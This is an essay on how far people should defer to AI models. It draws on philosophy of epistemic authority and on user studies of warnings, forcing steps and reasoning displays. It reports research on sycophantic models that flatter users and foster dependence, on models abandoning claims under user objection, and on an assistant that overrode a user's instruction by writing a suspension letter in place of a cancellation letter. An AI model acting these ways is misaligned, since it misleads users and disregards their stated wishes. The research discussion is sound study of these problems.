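Linda Zagzebski adapted Joseph Raz's theory of political authority into the preemption view, which holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the subject. If a virologist tells Ruth how an infection spreads, Ruth should believe it because the virologist does. She can still have her own hunches, but she should no longer count them for or against the belief.

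The main argument for this view concerns track records. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces it to Raz. Suppose the virologist is right 90% of the time and Ruth 60%. If Ruth always follows the virologist, she will also be right 90% of the time. If she substitutes her own answer on one question in ten, and picks those questions no better than chance, she drops to 87%.

The argument works only if the authority knows much more than the person deferring. Jäger points out that we wouldn't normally call someone an authority for being right 80% of the time when we are right 78% of the time. Authority can also lapse. In an example from Zagzebski, if a doctor who has always been sensible tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority.

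The standard objection is that experts don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and flew off without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. That may have been wise, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his reasons, which may have been good.

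### Weighing the expert's word with everything else

Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total-evidence view, on which people should treat an expert's word as a strong reason and add it to the reasons they already have. The main argument is that a good reason doesn't stop being good when an expert speaks. If someone has independent evidence for a claim that a virologist also believes, that evidence and the virologist's word together support the claim better than the virologist's word alone.

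Lackey adds that preemption could keep people deferring to bad leaders. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and if the leaders' views replace her own reasons, she has nothing left to correct them with. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't authorities at all, if being an authority requires actually knowing more. He concedes that this doesn't help people who pick the wrong leaders.

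The usual objection to weighing an expert's view alongside one's own reasons is that laypeople do it badly and end up less accurate than the expert. They may also count a reason twice if the expert has already considered it, although Jäger doubts that anyone has established this second objection.

The two views differ less on what to believe than they seem to. Suppose Ruth asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions. The model is right on 90 and she is right on 60, independently of each other. Both will be right on 54 questions and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 42, and the model will be right on 36 of those. So even if Ruth carefully weighs her own opinion, she should side with the model whenever they disagree. Her opinion should affect only her confidence, which should be higher when they agree (54 out of 58, or 93%) than when they don't (36 out of 42, or 86%).

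The answer changes when Ruth has a more reliable source than her own opinion. If the leaflet on her fridge is right 95% of the time, again independently of the model, it will be right in about two-thirds of their disagreements, so she should follow it. A defender of preemption could agree, on the grounds that the leaflet is the better authority.

### Applying this to AI

Lange thinks preemption looks especially attractive for AI, because some systems outperform human experts at narrow tasks and never get tired. But Lange thinks the objections to preemption are also stronger for AI. A layperson can notice when a human expert hesitates or contradicts herself, but an AI gives few such signs. If it also gives no reasons for its answer, someone who sets her own reasons aside has nothing to replace them with.

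Lange's solution is to defer by default to an AI that has proved reliable and to hold back in four circumstances, which apply to Ruth's question about rice as follows.

| When to hold back | Ruth's case | Does owning the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the area where the system has proved reliable | She knows of no tests of her model on food storage | No, though she could test it herself |
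| The system shows bias or keeps making errors | She may have caught it inventing facts | Somewhat, since the file stays the same |
| A comparably reliable source disagrees | The leaflet on her fridge does | No |
| She has a reason that the system probably didn't consider | Her fridge runs warm | No |

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, but with a proven system it works much like preemption until something goes wrong. The default applies to few systems so far. Lange requires sustained accuracy in a particular field, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice trouble. He thinks some medical imaging tools come close to meeting these requirements. A general-purpose assistant on a laptop does not, and Ruth would have to keep checking her copy's reliability herself.

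### Whether AI can be an authority at all

Many philosophers define an authority as someone who knows or understands more than other people. Language models probably have no beliefs, so on this definition they can't be authorities. Rico Hauswald (2025) would instead define an authority as anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that a person should believe what it indicates, according to Bell's summary in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026). Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age.

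Mizrahi (2025) gives two arguments against Hauswald in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", a term philosophers use for things that produce talk without regard for its truth, and the second is that they can't take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" It's a fair question, because a thermometer has no regard for the truth either and people are right to believe it. Mizrahi's argument about responsibility is harder to answer this way.

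Others look for a middle position. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both an instrument and an expert. According to *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), an AI system lacks the understanding that expertise requires, but a person who successfully "appropriates" one can form a hybrid with it that counts as both expert and authority. This argument depends on intellectual abilities that an owner like Ruth doesn't gain by downloading a file.

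Ruth needs to know how good her model's answers are as evidence about rice. Whether we call the model an "authority" matters little, just as tree rings are excellent evidence of a tree's age whatever we call them.

### What ownership is evidence of

Bell suggests that we treat an AI like a human witness when deciding whether to believe it. People choosing between human experts can check whether the experts agree, how often each has been right, and whether any has an interest in the answer. Owning an AI mostly affects the last of these.

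Ruth can rule out one conflict of interest, because no provider can adjust her model's answers for its own benefit. How much this helps her depends on what she asks. Suppose a hosted model would get 90 questions out of 100 right and her local model 80, but the provider's adjustments make some of the hosted model's right answers wrong. If three become wrong, the hosted model still gets 87 right and is more accurate than her local model. If Ruth mostly asks what to buy and 15 become wrong, the hosted model gets only 75 right, and her local model is more accurate.

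Ruth also knows which model produced the answer. A hosted service can switch models overnight, so its record last month is weaker evidence about today's answer. She can look up how her model did in published tests, but many owners run compressed copies, which may do worse than the full version that was tested.

This doesn't make an answer more accurate, and it leaves Ruth without the provider's monitoring and corrections. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one food question in a thousand. A company that handles a million food questions a day has about a thousand daily chances to discover the problem, while Ruth, who asks a few hundred a year, may never see it.

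Organisations that run their own models take over this work. The software consultancy Caktus runs two open-weight models on a workstation. McNulty and Copeland (2026), in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, count the time spent configuring, benchmarking and maintaining them as part of the cost. Caktus runs the models partly to keep clients' code on its own network and to depend less on other companies' policies. These good reasons for owning a model don't justify believing its output.

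Ruth can't easily see how often the model is wrong, so she risks assuming it is reliable because she can easily see that no company is interfering.

### How far behind local models are

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The group's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025, so the gap had not been closing.

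An open-weight model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models as of June on an index that combines several hard tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and had caught up with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Those comparisons cover open-weight models of any size, and most people can't run the largest ones at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. That estimate is now old, and the same card can run newer models, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking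 Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, but closed models have improved too. Ruth's ordinary laptop is less powerful than such a card, so her model is probably further behind.

People who use local models disagree about how much this matters. In *Local AI vs Cloud AI 2026*, Ganglani (2026) counted three YouTube creators who published contradictory verdicts within one week in November. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes running local models in a small software business. The graphics card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis doesn't trust the models to work unsupervised. They sometimes get stuck in loops or invent things, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card.

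A lag in months doesn't show how many more of Ruth's questions a local model would get wrong. The indexes use hard problems, and on an easy question both models may well be right. The difference in accuracy could be very small for spelling and large for tax law.

### When scepticism pays

As with Tom and Joan, the right amount of scepticism depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose Ruth is right 60% of the time on her own, whether or not the model is right, and falls back on her own answer whenever she rejects the model's. Her accuracy is then

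accuracy = a[c + 0.6(1 − c)] + 0.6(1 − a)(1 − w)

where a is the model's accuracy, and c and w are the rates at which she follows its correct and wrong answers. The first part covers the questions the model gets right. Ruth is right if she follows it, and still right 60% of the time if she doesn't. The second part covers the questions it gets wrong, where she can be right only by rejecting its answer and knowing better.

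The table compares four ways of using two models, one that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 75% of the time. These accuracies are invented and don't measure the real gap between hosted and local models.

| How Ruth uses the model | With the 90% model | With the 75% model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Trusting (follows 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones) | 87.6% | 75.0% |
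| Sceptical (follows 70% and 30%) | 83.4% | 76.5% |
| Perfectly selective (follows 100% and 0%) | 96.0% | 90.0% |

Ruth does 4.2 percentage points worse by being sceptical of the stronger model than by trusting it, but 1.5 points better by being sceptical of the weaker one. The two approaches do equally well when the model is right about 79% of the time.

With the stronger model, Ruth would do better still by following every answer, as the track-record argument implies. Rejecting some answers would beat this only if she were more than six times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one, because the model gives few wrong answers and she can fix only some of them. With the weaker model, she has to be only twice as likely. When she is sceptical, she rejects 70% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. That ratio of about 2.3 is high enough for the weaker model but far too low for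 the stronger one.

On these figures, Ruth could also lose accuracy by moving from a hosted model to a less accurate local one. Suppose she trusts a hosted model that is right 90% of the time, then moves to a local one that is right 75% of the time and becomes sceptical. Her scepticism suits the new model, but her accuracy still falls from 87.6% to 76.5%. Even if she learned to spot all its mistakes, she would only reach 90%. If the local model were right 87% of the time, though, she could stay as trusting as before and score 85.1%, a loss that might be reasonable in exchange for privacy.

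The calculation probably overstates the benefit of scepticism, because people and models often find the same questions hard. Suppose Ruth is right only 40% of the time on the questions the weaker model gets wrong, and still 60% of the time on the rest. She would then score 73% if sceptical and 74% if trusting, so scepticism would no longer have an advantage.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If Ruth throws out good rice, she loses a portion, but if she eats bad rice, she may be ill for days. She should therefore doubt "ten days" more than "one day", even if the model is equally likely to be wrong about both. She can also spend two minutes checking the leaflet, an option the formula leaves out.

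### Understanding the answer

Someone can score well on such questions but understand very little. If Ruth learns only that cooked rice keeps for a certain number of days, she won't know what to do after leaving it on the counter overnight.

Jäger argues that preemption fits badly with how people come to understand things. A good teacher usually wants pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong rather than drop their reasons and adopt hers, and she can't show them if they have set that reasoning aside. Some people are good at showing others their mistakes even when they don't know the answer themselves, as Plato's Socrates often didn't.

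Ruth could use a model in this way by giving it her reasons for thinking the answer is four days and asking what is wrong with them. She doesn't need to own the model to do this, and a weaker model may be worse at finding the flaw.

### Answering for a belief

A patient can hold a doctor responsible for her advice. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

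If that's right, running a model at home could make its answers weaker grounds for belief. A company might take responsibility for a hosted service, at least for some uses, as a hospital might for a diagnostic tool. The maker of an open-weight model has usually just released a file, which leaves Ruth to take responsibility for the answers herself. If she does so for "ten days" without checking, she is vouching to herself for something she doesn't know.

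Somebody has to answer for what Ruth does with a belief, even if a reliable source, such as tree rings, can give her good grounds for it when nobody answers for the source. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand intellectual work to AI built into their own minds or bodies are no less responsible for mistakes in the result, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers. If a person is still responsible when she uses an AI implant, she surely is when she uses a program on her laptop. If Ruth tells her guests that the rice is safe, she can't excuse herself by saying that the model was wrong, whoever runs it.

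### Questions without an agreed answer

The formula requires a value for the model's accuracy. No such value exists for questions like whether Ruth should leave her job, so a track record can't settle how far to defer on them. Even human authority is less clear-cut on such questions. Jäger notes that in philosophy, politics and religion, a beginner's naive question can expose something the expert has missed.

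People sometimes ask a model for its own judgment or decision on a subjective personal question, rather than for help in deciding. Cheng and colleagues call this using AI as an oracle. In 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, oracle requests made up a growing share of such questions. The participants underestimated how often they made these requests, and many were unhappy when they saw the results.

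Cheng and colleagues also analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants in another study and found that people who had used sycophantic or biased models treated AI more as an oracle. The research didn't compare owners with other users. But a downloaded model can be sycophantic too, and Ruth may ask her own model more personal questions because no company can read them.

Moral views may provide some protection against deferring too much. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026) found that trust in automation was a main factor in whether people treated AI as an authority, but that their moral attitudes affected how far they deferred in ethically sensitive cases.

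Older oracles could be useful without being accurate. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. A coin flip contains no information about Ruth's job, so she is free to ignore the result once she has noticed how she feels about it. A model gives her a confident answer fitted to what she has told it, which makes her own reaction harder to notice. If it recommends staying and she feels disappointed, she should give the disappointment more weight than the recommendation.

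## Which assistant designs protect judgment when the owner controls the settings?

Ruth would probably forget a resolution to defer less once her model had given her a few weeks of good answers. She could also change the assistant so that it puts a small obstacle in her way before she accepts an answer. Researchers have tested several changes of this kind, mostly on people who could not switch them off. Ruth can switch off anything on her own laptop, so a design protects her only if it works and she leaves it on.

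### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgment so that people reason about it, as a checklist does for a pilot. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on AI advice by showing 199 people photographs of meals and asking them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

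When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing step (answering first, clicking to see the suggestion or waiting for it). The forcing steps also raised how often people found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The researchers found no clear difference between the three steps.

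Across all questions, people with a forcing step did no better than the others (57% against 56%). They did better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong. The averages imply that they did slightly worse on the rest, at about 67% against 72%, though the study didn't test this separately. With a more accurate AI, the same gains and losses could have lowered their overall score.

Answering first looks better in a later experiment. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. People without AI got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT straight away got 49%, and those invited to answer on their own before getting the same help got 67%.

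This experiment can't show whether answering first helps people resist wrong answers from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's answers were always correct. It does suggest that people who commit to an answer don't necessarily stick with it. People who answered first also asked for help about twice as often as those who could consult ChatGPT immediately, which may explain much of their advantage.

Having users answer before they see the AI's answer is weak protection by itself. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, participants assessed tissue images independently before seeing an AI's estimate. They still moved an average of 51% of the way towards the AI's estimate, and they moved towards it whether this made their own estimates better or worse.

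A forcing step can also have people examine the AI's approach. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that an AI had produced for office writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan. Another had to consider how changing a step would alter the result, a third group did both, and the rest did neither.

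None of the exercises significantly reduced people's acceptance of faulty drafts compared with doing no exercise. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who did the what-if exercise, but the ranking reversed in an analysis of accuracy that adjusted for differences between participants. This evidence makes it hard to recommend either exercise to Ruth.

### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

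A warning takes less effort than an exercise. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. Their 397 participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw advice that was equally likely to be good or bad, and answered again.

One group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice, telling them to verify it. Another saw coloured highlighting on words the model had generated with low probability. A third got advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

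| What came with the advice | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| No stated answer | 58% | 37% |

Leaving out the answer and highlighting both clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced how often people followed correct advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two rates (p = 0.04). The researchers compared three designs on two tasks, so one such result could easily be luck.

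In the jar task, nothing made people significantly more selective about which advice they followed. Leaving out the final number meant people had to do a small sum to get it, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful.

Ruth could add a disclaimer to her assistant in a minute, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and their participants saw it only four times. Highlighting marks words the model was unlikely to produce, which aren't necessarily the false ones. If the model has firmly learned the mistake about rice, "ten days" might not be highlighted.

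An assistant can also express doubt in a sentence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on answers that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but". Explanations could make people rely on an assistant more, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. A source seems the most useful of these options to Ruth, since she can open it and check.

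In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all of the same kind. The table shows how often people misclassified those 10 pictures with the AI's help.

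| Warning | Errors without it | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 29% | 13% |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 30% | About 17% |
| The same general warning, repeated in a new experiment | 35% | 32% |

The warnings worked in the first two experiments, although in the first their effect was clear only in the second half of the task. In the third, any effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People in that experiment who saw no AI recommendations misclassified only 4% of these pictures, far fewer than even those who had read the warning.

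Wording may matter. In the first experiment, a third group learned that the AI was *right* 80% of the time, which is equivalent to the 20% error rate another group was told about. The third group made errors on 20% of the pictures, a rate between those of the other two groups, but the difference from the group told the AI's error rate could be due to chance.

The warnings didn't make people noticeably worse on the pictures where the AI was right. That is encouraging, but most of those pictures were so easy that almost nobody got them wrong anyway. A warning works best when people can check the advice by looking. Ruth can't see bacteria in rice, so a warning would help her only if it led her to check the leaflet on her fridge.

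In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and gave people more pictures to classify. People who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24% of the kind it had gotten wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people who had never used it. This is weak evidence that a warning limits how much error people absorb from a faulty system, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

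### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Someone who runs the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 can read all of it, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users a summary. The written reasoning may not describe how the model reached its answer, so full access may help owners less than it seems to.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displaying a model's reasoning can encourage deference. Reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud makes a model seem capable of judgment. People may then rely on its judgment instead of their own if they also believe that it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues report no experiment and don't claim that showing the reasoning always increases deference, but they still want to discourage people from asking models to give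 reasons for their answers.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers eight hard science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The rates for wrong answers below are derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

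| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning raised people's acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so they told the two apart as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. But with about 100 judgments of wrong answers in each group, differences of a few points mean very little.

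Arguments for and against were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a point. They also helped most when people doubted they could solve the problem themselves, as Ruth does with food safety. A DeepSeek model also wrote these arguments, so an owner could set up the same thing at home by hiding the reasoning and having the model make a short case for "ten days" and another against it.

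### An assistant that pleases its owner

Ruth will judge these designs partly by how they feel to use, which could mislead her. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, several of them open-weight, on posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

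They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Compared with people whose chatbot didn't flatter them, those with a sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

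None of these people could adjust their chatbot. But suppose Ruth tries three system prompts for a week each and keeps the one whose answers seem best. If she reacts as they did, she will tend to keep the most agreeable one, and each later adjustment could make her assistant more agreeable, even if no company wanted that.

The owner might also remove a forcing step because she dislikes it. Buçinca and colleagues found only small average differences in how much people trusted and liked the designs, and these could be due to chance. But people who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that people considered the what-if exercise more helpful than the search for assumptions, although they accepted more faulty drafts with the what-if exercise.

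The people who benefit from a forcing step may be the ones who most want to remove it. Among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, forcing reduced the rate of following wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%, but these participants clearly trusted and liked the forcing designs less. The other participants showed no such dislike, but their smaller improvement, from 50% to 37%, could be due to chance. If hobbyists who run their own models enjoy effortful thinking, many of them would benefit from a step they would prefer to switch off.

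An assistant can also start agreeing with its owner more without any change to the settings. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026), Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou describe a study that tested five models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed with a user more when they had information about that user. For three of the five, a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. A local assistant that summarises Ruth's old conversations could also start agreeing with her more.

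Ruth can also use her control to instruct her model to argue with her, as some of the people Skjuve and colleagues surveyed did with theirs. A company might not offer this by default, because Cheng and colleagues point out that sycophancy keeps people coming back, which gives developers little reason to curb it. Hosted assistants accept such instructions too, but Ruth can also fine-tune her model, and no provider can later undo her work.

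However, disagreement on demand is a poor guide to the truth. A model told to challenge whatever Ruth thinks will argue against four days as readily as against ten. Staiman and Zhou warn that a standing instruction to challenge one's assumptions can produce a ritual paragraph of mild caveats. They suggest first asking the question without revealing a preferred answer, then revealing that answer and asking the model whether it changes anything.

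### What a model does when its user objects

Ruth might try to test an answer by objecting to it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 models respond to objections. They asked the models for facts, explanations and advice, then answered each reply with a scripted challenge, such as "That's completely false", that gave no new evidence.

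The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15%, and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They validated the user in 85% of replies and apologized in a third. Most of the replies with an apology kept the original claim, so an apology is weak evidence that the model has changed its answer.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while DeepSeek 7B, an older open-weight model that the researchers ran locally, did so in 40%. But a model's general capability didn't reliably predict how it would respond, so Ruth can't assume from a model's size whether it will keep its claim.

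Alnasser and colleagues didn't score whether the original claims were true, so a model that never backs down isn't necessarily better. Ruth risks treating the model's backing down as confirmation that she is right. If she objects to "ten days" and the model drops it, her conclusion will be right, but the model's response will be poor evidence for it, because the model might have dropped a correct answer just as easily. She could check how easily it drops correct answers by objecting to some that she knows are right.

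### A routine for the laptop

Ruth could combine the more promising ideas. Suppose her program asks for her answer and her confidence, from 0 to 100, before it shows the model's answer. It saves these but doesn't pass them to the model, because its answer might shift towards hers. She then reads the model's answer and, if the question matters, one from an unrelated model. Finally, she enters her decision, and the program logs any change from her first answer. It also occasionally mixes in a question to which it already has the correct answer.

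The first screen should include "I don't know" as an option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were much less willing to suspend judgment when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Having money at stake made them only modestly more willing to do so. If Ruth records "I don't know" before she sees any advice, she will at least have a reminder that her later certainty came from the model.

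| Part of the routine | Tested or proposed? |
|---|---|
| Answering first | Tested, with mixed results |
| Recording confidence and "I don't know" | Researchers use such records, but their value as a protection at home is untested |
| Hiding one's own view from the model | Proposed by Staiman and Zhou |
| Asking a second model | Proposed |
| Logging changed answers | The measure is established, but the benefit of keeping a log is untested |
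| Questions with known answers | Proposed, with indirect support from Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback |

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68 questions and be right on 64 of those, or 94%. But if they are both wrong on 12 questions instead of 4, they will agree on 84 and be right on 72, or 86%, only a little better than the 80% Ruth gets from one model. Two compressed copies of the same model would be nearly useless as a check on each other.

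For the log, Ruth could use the switch fraction, a measure described in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) of how often people change their first answer to match the AI's. The fraction alone doesn't distinguish a selective user like Joan from one like Tom, so Ruth would have to count her switches to right and wrong answers separately. She can do that only on questions with known answers, which is why the routine needs them. She would also need time to collect enough answers, because a small sample gives an imprecise rate. If she disagreed with 16 wrong answers and switched to 5 of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

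Finding good test questions is hard because a decent model gets most questions right, and Ruth can't test herself on mistakes she has already looked up. Her program could run the model on a public set of questions with an answer key and keep some that it gets wrong, without showing her which. The questions should cover subjects she uses the model for. The program should also give her the correct answer right afterwards, or she may remember the wrong one.

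Owning the model makes this easier, since its mistakes will still be there next month. The rest of the routine doesn't depend on ownership. A subscriber to a hosted chatbot can write her answer in a notebook before she asks, and consult a second company's model. But Ruth can build the first step into the software, so she doesn't have to remember it.

The routine also takes time. If Ruth asks 2,000 questions a year and the first step takes 20 seconds, she will spend about 11 hours a year on it. It would be sensible to use it only for subjects such as health and money, but then she has to recognize when a question falls under one of them, and she may not think of a question about leftover rice as a health question.

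### Delaying changes to the settings

On a busy evening Ruth will be tempted to turn the routine off. She could prepare for this with a commitment device, a step taken in advance to make a later choice harder, such as leaving a credit card at home before going shopping. For example, she could set her program to wait 24 hours before removing any protection but to add new ones immediately. Or she could ask a friend to keep the password for those settings.

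None of the experiments described here tested this proposal. The delay should help with impulses. If Ruth wants to skip the first step because dinner is burning, she probably won't still want to the next day. The delay would help less with steady irritation, because she could remove the step for good by waiting 24 hours once. She could address that by making each exemption expire after a week, so that she has to keep deciding to go without the protection.

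Ruth can always get around her own rules by deleting the program or asking a hosted chatbot about the rice instead. A provider could enforce a delay more firmly because she couldn't delete its code, but the provider could also remove the delay at any time. For Ruth's own delay to work, avoiding it only has to be more trouble than doing the step it protects.

An owner shouldn't leave it to the model to decide when to hold her to her earlier wishes. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that override a person's current instruction based on what they have learned about her. In an experiment with 360 people, one version of an assistant wrote a suspension letter when asked for a cancellation letter. Of the people who used that version, 75% sent its letter, including 11 who said they still wanted to cancel.

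Yang distinguishes this from cases where a person has authorised an assistant to keep to a lasting rule, as Ruth would. But a model could misidentify the rule she meant or apply it to something else. An ordinary timer doesn't have to interpret her rule, and Ruth can read the few lines of code that run it.
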